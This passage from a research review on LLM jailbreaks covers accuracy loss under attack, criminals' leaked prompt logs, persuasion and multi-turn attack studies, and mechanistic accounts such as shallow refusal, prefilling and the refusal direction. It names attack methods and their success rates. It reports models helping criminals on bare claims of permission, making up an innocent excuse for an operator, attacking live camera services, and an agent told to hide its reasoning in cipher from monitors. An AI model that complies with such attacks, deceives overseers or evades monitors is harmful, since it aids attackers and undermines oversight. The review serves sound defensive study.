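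They calculated accuracy under the jailbreak only from questions that the model answered, so refusals don't add to the tax.

For example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right. It got 32.3% right under an attack that split the question into pieces and disguised the answer. The tax was

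(74.2 − 32.3) / 74.2 ≈ 56%.

A second attack of the same kind left accuracy at 49%, a tax of about 34%. Because of this difference, Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could probably find versions that reduce accuracy even less.

The tax is difficult to measure on harmful requests because checking the answers takes expertise and outside researchers rarely have an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues instead took maths and biology questions with known answers and used standing instructions or extra training to make models refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to involve things like bombs, so that the model's own safety training would make it refuse. As a control, they reworded the same problems to involve unicorns and magic potions.

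The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied widely between attacks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems, but under PAIR as few as 8% or so of its answers were right, a relative drop of 91%. Filling the prompt with sample exchanges reduced accuracy only slightly, but it worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. TAP and GCG succeeded about equally often on the maths problems, but TAP reduced accuracy far more.

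PAIR did very well on StrongREJECT but very badly on the maths problems. This is probably because StrongREJECT scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, and a wrong answer can be both. Rewording a maths problem can also easily spoil it, since changing one number changes the answer. Nikolić and colleagues told PAIR's attacker model to change only the text around the question, but the loss of accuracy remained large.

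The jailbreak tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, seems to depend more on how much the attack changes the task than on how much work the attack takes. Translation is a simple attack, but Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest maths problems under it. GCG needs a long search but leaves the question unchanged.

### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that the "jailbreak tax", the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, was about as high on Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as on the versions with 8 and 70 billion. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues found a different trend in Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five science benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting the model to work through the question and kept the best result.

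Under the jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum level of reasoning lost 7.7%. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, average accuracy under the jailbreaks, and the share lost.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
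| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT (text only) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios, a benchmark of long questions about multi-step laboratory procedures. Without it, the average loss would be about 3.5%.

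CloningScenarios also shows why a higher tax doesn't always mean a worse result for the attacker. With its ordinary settings, Opus 4.6 scored 75.8% normally and 62.7% under the jailbreaks, a tax of about 17%. Maximum reasoning raised the tax to 24.5%, but it also raised the jailbroken score to 73.2%. Attackers care about how good the answers are compared with those from other available models. On GPQA Diamond, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored 87.3%, higher than the 83.3% that the earlier Opus 4.5 scored without a jailbreak.

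The two studies may disagree because they tested different attacks. Most of the templates in the later study either leave the question unchanged or encode it in a way a capable model can reverse. If the attacker model in PAIR or TAP drops or distorts part of the question, even a capable target can't recover it. The later study also tried harder to get good answers, using ten prompting methods. It covers only Claude models, so the trend might be weaker in other models.

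#### Multiple-choice questions as a stand-in

All five benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so guessing can hide some of the damage. GPQA Diamond offers four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. If we count only the score above that level, Haiku 4.5's loss rises from the 39.5% in the table to about 64%, while Opus 4.6's rises only from 5.5% to 7.6%.

Half of the ten prompting methods also showed the answer options in plain text after the model had worked on the encoded question, so a model that had misread the question could still use them to guess well. A real attacker has no list of possible answers and usually needs the model to write a procedure that works, which is harder than recognising the right option. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed losses on harmless questions would carry over to harmful ones.

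### Why ciphers cost weak models more

Under a cipher attack, a model has to decode the question before it can solve it, and sometimes has to encode its answer too. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when it can read them and 25% when it has to guess. If it can decode half of the questions, its accuracy is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 25% = 52.5%,

a tax of about 34%. A model with the same knowledge that can decode 95% of the questions scores about 77%, a tax of only 3%.

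Zhu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.79) between decoding the question and answering it correctly in transcripts from three of the models. Opus 4.5 could read at least four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Base64, which had sharply lowered GPT-4o's exam scores in 2024, barely lowered those of the stronger Claude models. A few ciphers were difficult for every model, including one that hides text in a modified Fibonacci sequence.

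Jailbreaks without ciphers stopped causing a large loss in performance at a lower level of model capability than those with ciphers. The loss from role play and fake instructions dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, the next most capable model, and mostly stayed below 10% for models more capable than that.

Longer attacks generally reduce a model's accuracy more. Across the 28 jailbreaks, the rank correlation between the number of tokens an attack added and the loss of accuracy was 0.69, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The pattern also held separately for ciphers (0.59) and for the other attacks (0.72). How unusual the text looked made no clear difference. A long encoding gives a model more chances to make a mistake, which would explain the result for ciphers, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test why long attacks of other kinds reduce accuracy more.

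### Whether complexity handicaps attackers

Complicated jailbreaks made answers somewhat worse for the models of 2024 and for Haiku 4.5, but most of that loss has gone for Opus 4.6, at least on single questions. When complicated jailbreaks do make answers worse, better safeguards make attacks harder to find and also make the successful ones less useful. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the second benefit when they argue that a model is safe to release.

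Even an attack that is complicated to find can be simple for the model to read. Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses an automated search to find a short text that, placed before a request, gets it past a safeguard classifier. The attack reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning by only 2%. The question stays in plain language, so the model can probably ignore the added text and answer normally. In a separate test of 135 of these texts on Sonnet 4.5, the ones that were best at getting past the classifier damaged the answers no more than the rest.

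The GCG strings in the study also did almost no harm to any model's answers. That seems to contradict *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024), which warns that garbled text in a prompt can lead to incoherent answers. But Zhu and colleagues took their strings from an existing dataset, and the strings may have had little effect of any kind on Claude. A string strong enough to overcome the model's refusals might also do more damage to its answers.

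The penalty may last longer when a model works as an agent over many steps. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse harmful requests. At first, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, where a monitor could easily have spotted the harmful task, so the researchers told it to keep its reasoning and its instructions to other agents in cipher. Nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, cut its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions.

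Even then, the agent often slipped back into plain text, staying in code for between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Its score fell by 60.7% with Morse code, but by only 1.7% with ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

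## What do attackers use in practice, and how often does it work?

Elaborate jailbreaks take effort and can make a model's answers worse, so attackers have good reason to try something simple first. Records of real misuse suggest that many do, and that simple attempts often work. The success rate is unknown because the companies that publish these records don't count the attempts. Experiments give success rates, but only for requests that researchers chose.

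### What criminals type

*Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat research group Talos, analyses prompt logs from criminals' machines. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and similar tools log the user's prompts on the computer running the tool. The criminals accidentally exposed their logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

The researchers found that most of the time the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. They found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. Users often claimed to own the system they were attacking. Others said the work was part of a bug bounty programme or a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking on systems set up for that purpose.

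In one case, an operator wanted to email tens of millions of addresses to find out which were still in use. The model objected that many of the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. The operator then claimed the addresses belonged to former users of his own website. The model dropped its objection and made up an innocent explanation for why the names of the data files pointed to other companies.

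Claiming to have permission is one of the common families of attack, and some users made the claim only once. A fraud operator, probably a Russian speaker, saved a note in the model's memory that all targets were approved in advance, so every later session started from that assumption.

Models sometimes refused. One user asked for a tool that floods websites with traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network. The model began to object around when large numbers of hijacked Android TVs were connecting, but it had already written the basic tool. When a model refused to look for weaknesses in a Telegram app, a Spanish-speaking operator switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work. Across another user's 64 sessions, the model was inconsistent. It refused to run an exploit against a live website without written permission, but in other sessions it accepted a short claim of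 ownership and helped with password attacks.

Cisco Talos gives no total number of logs or attackers and no success rate, so outsiders can't check what "most of the time" means. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, which could affect which cases the researchers chose to describe. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that companies should not trust the safeguards in models and should build their own protections, and Cisco sells products of that kind. But Anthropic, which has the opposite interest as an AI developer, has described some of the same methods.

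### Splitting the work into harmless parts

In the logs, users also split harmful projects across several sessions and files. The most developed example is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems without human supervision. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with narrow roles, such as scouting for targets, and wrote 15 playbooks for different stages of an attack. They described the tasks in neutral words and told no agent the whole goal. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. The operators broke into several systems, mostly in Southeast Asia.

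Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same approach in weapons development. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, hid what the software was for, and split the work so that no single session revealed the full aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

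Splitting a harmful task into pieces doesn't fit well into the seven families of published jailbreaks. Gradual escalation is the closest, but it ends with a request that the model should refuse, and a well-split task may never include one. Benchmarks such as HarmBench miss this method because they score one harmful request at a time. Training a model to refuse more reliably may not help much, since each piece could be a normal programming task. To detect the attack, a developer has to look at a user's activity across sessions, and even that fails if the user opens several accounts or gives some of the pieces to another company's model.

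### How much persuasion adds

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion that psychologists have found to work on people. For each principle, they wrote two prompts of similar length and tone, only one of which used the principle. In the authority pair, for example, a famous scientist asks the question in one prompt and a stranger asks it in the other.

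All the prompts asked how to make a regulated drug or chemical. The researchers used six substances and three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash), all with reasoning switched on. They ran each combination 500 times, which gives

3 models × 6 substances × 7 principles × 2 versions × 500 = 126,000 conversations.

Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | Without persuasion | With persuasion | Gain in points |
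|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof (others do it too) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Commitment did best by a wide margin. Here it is a one-step form of gradual escalation, in which the user first asks about a related but less sensitive substance, then asks for the real target once the model has answered. The average gain for the other six principles is about 12 points.

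Meincke and colleagues conclude that a malicious user doesn't need technical jailbreaks, but their results support this only for borderline requests. They used a pilot test to choose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. This was a sensible way to detect an effect, but it excluded the requests that models refuse most reliably. The study didn't test encoded or optimised attacks, so it can't show whether persuasion works better or worse than those. The scoring also rewarded specific details such as quantities and temperatures, so a detailed but wrong recipe could have counted as full compliance.

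#### Small changes in wording

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary version of the study, found a much larger effect on an older model, GPT-4o mini. The prompts asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. In 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. When the researchers tested more insults and drugs, the gain fell from about 39 percentage points to 28.

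The prompts without persuasion all asked the same question about lidocaine, but the model answered between 0.7% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the words around the question. Those differences are larger than the average effect of persuasion. Some of these prompts may have made the model more cautious. In the one used to test authority, the user mentions that someone with no knowledge of AI recommended asking. A plain request might have worked more often, in which case the study overstates how much an attacker gains from citing an expert.

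#### A technique that can backfire

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested another technique that works on people. The user first asks for too much, waits for a refusal, and then asks for less. Jordan tried this on nine models with 60 questions, asking each question ten times per condition. The questions asked for a negative opinion about a type of institution, so a harmful answer would have been rude or unfair rather than dangerous.

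On Claude Opus 5, compliance rose from 29.3% for direct requests to 65.8% after a refusal. Compliance also rose on three other Claude models. It fell from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by about 16 percentage points on both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other two models showed no clear change.

Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models in the Wharton study, where all seven principles raised its compliance. So one kind of persuasion can make a model more resistant even when others make it more compliant. Jordan also tried the technique on six of the models, using requests from public benchmarks that they sometimes refused. None became significantly more compliant. Those requests mostly asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 questions asked only for an opinion. Attackers who want usable help may therefore gain nothing from the technique.

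### One message or several

The second Cisco report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), compares attacks that use one message with attacks that use several. In May 2026, Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models. They also ran 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% with one message and from 7.9% to 88.3% with several. The table shows nine of the models.

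| Model | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

A model that resists single prompts can be much weaker in a conversation, as Gemini 3 Pro was. Amazon's Nova models had lower attack success rates in conversation, which is harder to explain. An attacker who can send several messages could always start with the best single prompt, so a longer conversation shouldn't make a model safer. The two tests probably used requests or prompts of different difficulty. If so, that difference may also explain part of the increase for the other models.

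Success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over all models, success rates for the five multi-message strategies ranged from 20.0% (Crescendo) to 29.9% (role play). Within each strategy, the gap between the weakest and strongest model was at least 79 percentage points. Switching on reasoning halved the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast. An attacker who can choose the model therefore gains more by finding a weak one than by improving the attack.

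These percentages don't measure how often real attackers succeed. Conley and Chang deliberately included many prompts that already had high success rates, and they tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have. Single prompts succeeded most often at producing hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so a successful attack may produce only swearing rather than help with a weapon. In the longer conversations, the rate was 61.3% for requests in the "murder" category but only 3.7% for bomb threats. These two rates are rough because they come from only 75 and 54 attacks respectively across all 15 models, but they show how much an overall rate depends on the mix of requests.

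### Why the records contain so few elaborate attacks

Attackers usually stop once they find a method that works. Someone who gets working malware by claiming to own a server has no reason to learn a cipher. The logs are therefore good evidence that simple methods are enough for many requests, but not evidence of which method is stronger.

A method's share of successful jailbreaks can be a misleading measure of how well it works. Suppose 100 attackers all begin by claiming to have permission, and 60 succeed. Of the other 40, 30 switch to a model with no safety training and ten try an elaborate jailbreak, which works for nine of them. Claims of permission then account for 60 of the 69 successful jailbreaks, or 87%. But the elaborate jailbreak worked 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the claim of permission, and it was tried only where that claim had already failed.

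The available records may also underrepresent careful attackers. Cisco Talos could study only people careless enough to expose their logs, and more careful attackers may use more careful methods. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's researchers studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had to detect the activity before it could ban an account, so the people who disguised their requests best are the least likely to appear. The researchers also selected accounts with enough detail to classify. Neither source measures the share of all attackers who use simple methods.

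Most of this evidence concerns hacking, and developers guard some other subjects more heavily. Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic's safeguard classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The platform's developers had the software use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, rather than look for a better jailbreak. In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only two of the company's weakest models because the classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, and it does not accuse the scientists of intending harm.

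The cipher-heavy expert attacks that Zhu and colleagues collected also look very different from those in the criminals' logs. The specialists who wrote them were trying to break a particular defence, as in the contests that developers hold to test their safeguards, so they couldn't switch to an easier model.

### When the model is supposed to help

Some of the compliance in the logs may not be a failure of safety training. Companies pay security researchers to attack their systems, and developers want models to help with that work. Biasini told Axios that this puts the models in a difficult position. Cisco Talos found one user, apparently a legitimate researcher, who gave the model a list of systems that a real bug bounty programme allowed people to test. The model helped document more than 40 findings. A criminal could write a similar list, and the model could not reliably distinguish it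 from a real one.

If a developer's policy is to help anyone who plausibly claims permission, a model that follows it will also give liars the help meant for honest testers. Training the model to refuse more often would stop some criminals, but also many of the people who fix security flaws. Checking who the user is avoids that trade-off. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now sends riskier security work through a verification programme, so that people who defend systems can keep using its models for it.

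Biology has the same problem. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, work that could lead to medicines or weapons. Its classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons. Counting these conversations as successful jailbreaks would be a mistake, even if the research turned out to be dangerous.

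Policy can't excuse everything the model did in the logs, though. In two cases, the model already had information that contradicted the user's claim. A Chinese-speaking user kept describing the work as a capture-the-flag contest, but the targets appeared to be live services, including platforms that stream surveillance cameras. Over two long sessions, the model carried out more than 4,200 actions and found a way to watch recordings without an account. Another user acknowledged that a shared server didn't belong to the target, and later sessions still included password attacks on it.

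## Do simple and optimised attacks exploit the same weakness?

A criminal can stop a model from refusing by lying about owning a server, and an algorithm can do it by finding a string of gibberish. If the lie and the gibberish exploit the same weakness, a developer could stop both by fixing it. Success rates can't show whether they do, but researchers can get better evidence by changing one part of an attack at a time, and by measuring and altering the activity inside a model.

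### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. An attacker exploits the conflict by giving a harmless-looking instruction that the model can't follow if it refuses.

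The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers many more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model may be able to answer a request in a form that it was not trained to refuse.

Refusal suppression, a simple attack, and GCG, an optimised one, both exploit competing objectives. In refusal suppression, the user's rules about wording prevent a normal refusal. GCG works because the model's general training leads it to continue once it has begun by agreeing. The simple Base64 attack and the optimised emoji puzzle that Ma and colleagues' coding agent developed both exploit mismatched generalisation.

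These placements are loose. GCG would also fit under mismatched generalisation, because ordinary safety training is unlikely to include anything like its gibberish. If nearly any attack can go in one category or the other, the scheme is hard to prove wrong.

Wei and colleagues tested some of its predictions. They sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two models from 2023, using attacks that differed in only one part. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer.

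| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin with an eager phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin with a greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules that discourage refusing | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for the request and the answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 for the answer only | 6% | 3% |
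| Eager opening, rules and Base64 together | 56% | 66% |

The content of the rules clearly mattered. On GPT-4, rules that discourage refusing worked on eight of the 32 requests, and the reversed rules worked on none. The result for openings is weaker, because the difference between seven requests and two could be chance.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, usually couldn't read Base64, and the attack worked on only one request. GPT-4 could read it and was easier to break this way, as mismatched generalisation predicts. But the attack on GPT-4 worked much better when the answer had to be in Base64 too. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that how an answer begins affects whether the model refuses. If so, Base64 works partly for the same reason as telling the model how to begin its answer.

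Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack but remained vulnerable to Base64. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role play. If both attacks exploited the same weakness and this training had fixed it, the training would also have helped against Base64. However, the model also refused a harmless request in a role-play prompt, so it may have learned only to reject role-play wording. In that case, we would learn little from its resistance about why either attack works.

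Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data and described their evidence as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two explanations as hypotheses. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, such combinations should work because they are further from anything in the safety training. But they would also work if each attack weakened refusal a little and the effects added up.

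### The opening of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and call this shallow safety alignment.

To test this, they compared safety-trained models with the versions from before safety training. Both versions read the same harmful answers, and at each token the researchers measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. The measure, called KL divergence, is

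D(p, q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)],

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the two models give to token t, and the sum covers all possible tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the untrained model 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 1.54. If the models make identical predictions, it is zero. On both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

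A model without safety training can look safe if its answers begin with a refusal. Before safety training, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers began its answers with the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The model had already learned that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to help.

The weakness follows from how the probabilities multiply:

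p(harmful answer) = p(opening) × p(rest, given the opening).

Suppose that, before safety training, a model has a 50% chance of beginning a harmful answer and an 80% chance of finishing it once it has begun, which makes the chance of a complete answer 40%. If safety training cuts the first chance to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.08% and the model looks very safe. But an attacker who can get the opening some other way still has an 80% chance of getting the rest.

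Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach models more than this. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. When a model is instead rewarded for its own safe answers, it almost never produces a harmful opening once it has learned to start with a refusal, so training rarely teaches it to recover from one.

#### Several ways to get the same opening

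On this account, attacks that look very different all depend on how the model's answer begins. A user can tell the model how to begin, and an attacker who controls the software can write the opening directly, a method called prefilling. GCG searches for a prompt suffix that makes the opening likely, and repeated sampling generates answers until one happens to begin that way. On the safety-trained Llama 2 7B, prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 42.1% of the time, and prefilling 40 succeeded 57.0% of the time.

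Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests at first, and to 88.9% after training on 100 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues repeated the training but strongly limited changes to the first five tokens of the model's answers, the rate was only 4.6%, so the model kept most of its refusals.

Almost any successful jailbreak produces an answer that doesn't open with a refusal, so an agreeing opening confirms that the attack worked but doesn't explain why. A user who claims to own a server, for example, may get an agreeing opening because the model treats the claim as true. Prefilling is a stronger test of the account because it changes only the opening. On Llama 2 7B, it worked for about half of the requests, so something beyond the opening must have stopped the others.

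GCG also seems to depend on more than the opening of the answer. Training Llama 2 7B to refuse after a harmful start cut the success rate of prefilling five tokens from 42.1% to 2.8%, but cut GCG's only from 36.5% to 18.4%. This may be partly because GCG can search for a new suffix on the retrained model, while the prefilled text stays the same. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports that models resist prefilling better when they suppress harmful text more strongly later in an answer.

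#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The weakness persists in much newer models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports tests by the research organisation FAR.AI on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers started its answer with the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%.

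The 99.4% is the highest rate found, so it overstates the typical result. Still, Kimi had the knowledge to answer and could decline when asked directly, yet changing the opening was enough to undo nearly all of its refusals. This is much stronger evidence of shallow refusal than the results for Llama 2. It doesn't show whether role play or GCG would break Kimi for the same reason.

Prefilling is also unavailable to many attackers. Anyone running a model on their own computer can write the start of its answer, but users of a company's service can do so only if the company allows it. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model, notes that developers can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A single text that works on those copies can therefore keep working indefinitely.

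### Two theories from 2026

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, treat a jailbreak as safety training in reverse. In safety training, an algorithm changes a model to earn a higher reward for safe answers. A jailbreaker leaves the model alone and looks for prompts that earn a higher reward for unsafe answers. The reward R for adding suffix q to request x is the log probability of a chosen harmful answer, which is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. An ideal attacker who also wanted natural-sounding text would write each suffix with probability

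ρ*(q | x) = ρ₀(q | x) × exp(R(x, q) / β) / Z(x).

Here ρ₀ is the probability that an ordinary language model would write q, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A large β keeps the suffix close to ordinary text. When β is very small, the result is whatever suffix scores best, which could be gibberish.

Beetham and colleagues approximate this attacker by having GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write N suffixes and keeping the best. They prove that, on one measure, the shortfall from the best possible attacker is at most

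D / (N − 1),

where D is the KL divergence between the suffixes the best attacker would write and those GPT-2 would write. Going from 11 tries to 101 lowers this limit from D/10 to D/100. But D is large if the best suffixes are ones that GPT-2 would hardly ever produce, and the limit is then of little use unless N is large too.

On six older models, this attack succeeded 32.7% of the time with one suffix and 79.5% with 100, compared with 86.4% for GCG with one suffix. GPT-2 wrote 100 suffixes in under 15 seconds, while GCG took about 15 minutes to find one. Random sampling and gradient search can therefore pursue the same goal with fairly similar success. But the theory describes the attacker's goal, and its formulas would hold even if every suffix exploited a different flaw in the model.

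Beetham and colleagues also propose Safety-Net, a measure of how well a model's safety training withstands attack. They prove an upper limit on it, which depends on how far the safe and unsafe rewards differ, and report that it correlates with attack success in a small test. An upper limit can show that a model has little protection but can't guarantee that it has much, because the true value could be far below the limit.

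*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models attacks as a game in which an attacker hides a harmful intent by combining skills such as role play, metaphor and fiction, and a defender tries to detect it. The attacker's best strategy closely resembles many existing jailbreaks. The attacker also has a built-in advantage in the game, because the skills can be combined in more ways than a defender can realistically monitor.

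Huang's 20 text changes alone allowed 1,350 combinations. This variety would help attackers less if a model learned to recognise a request however it was disguised, rather than learning each disguise separately.

Hidden intent is a natural explanation for role play and ciphers but a poor one for GCG, where the harmful request appears in plain words before the suffix. If the game describes readable jailbreaks correctly, that is a reason to think GCG works differently.

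### A direction for refusal

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for a common mechanism directly. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) recorded activations in 13 open models as they processed 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction along which the two kinds of request differ.

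To remove this direction, they scaled it to length one, called it r, and replaced each activation x with

x′ = x − (r · x) r.

If an activation had only two numbers, with x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then r · x would be 3 and x′ would be (0, 4). The calculation removes the part of x that lies along r and keeps the rest.

When researchers removed the direction, models that normally refused nearly all harmful requests began to answer them. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. The direction therefore affects whether a model refuses, rather than merely accompanying refusals.

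On HarmBench, removing the refusal direction from the weights of Qwen 7B gave a success rate of 79.2%, almost the same as GCG's 79.5%. On Llama 2 7B, the rate was 79.9% without the model's standard system prompt but only 22.6% with it. That prompt contains safety guidelines, which the model apparently still followed to some extent. Refusal may therefore not depend entirely on this direction.

#### How suffixes weaken the signal

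Arditi and colleagues also tested one gibberish suffix on Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests produced a strong signal along the refusal direction, and adding random text of the same length hardly changed it. The suffix reduced the signal to roughly the level produced by harmless requests.

They traced this change to attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each earlier token influences the current one. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally drew mainly on the request. When the suffix was added, they drew less on the request and more on the suffix.

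This was one suffix on one small model, but *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found a similar effect across GCG suffixes. The suffix captures attention at the last few tokens before the answer begins, and suffixes that work on more requests capture it more strongly. Reducing the effect inside the model made GCG less successful, with little harm to the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Rewarding the effect during the search produced more universal suffixes. Together, these results are good evidence that capturing attention helps GCG work. The experiments covered only suffixes, so a false claim or a role might weaken refusal in another way.

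*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the refusal direction to study a far simpler case, in which a model has to answer hazardous multiple-choice questions with a single letter. According to the paper's title, this format suppresses refusal. That result would also fit the account of Qi and colleagues, since a one-letter answer leaves no room to open with a refusal.

### Changes that carry over between attacks

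Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared hand-written attacks and GCG in the same models. For each type of attack, they averaged the difference in activations between the same requests with and without the attack, and called the result a jailbreak vector. The vectors for different attacks pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

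The researchers then took prompts that had succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the model's activations as it answered. The table shows the share of these prompts that still succeeded, averaged over all attack types tested.

| Attack that supplied the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Refusal suppression | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
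| An amoral character | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| A request to write an encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| None (random vector) | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% |

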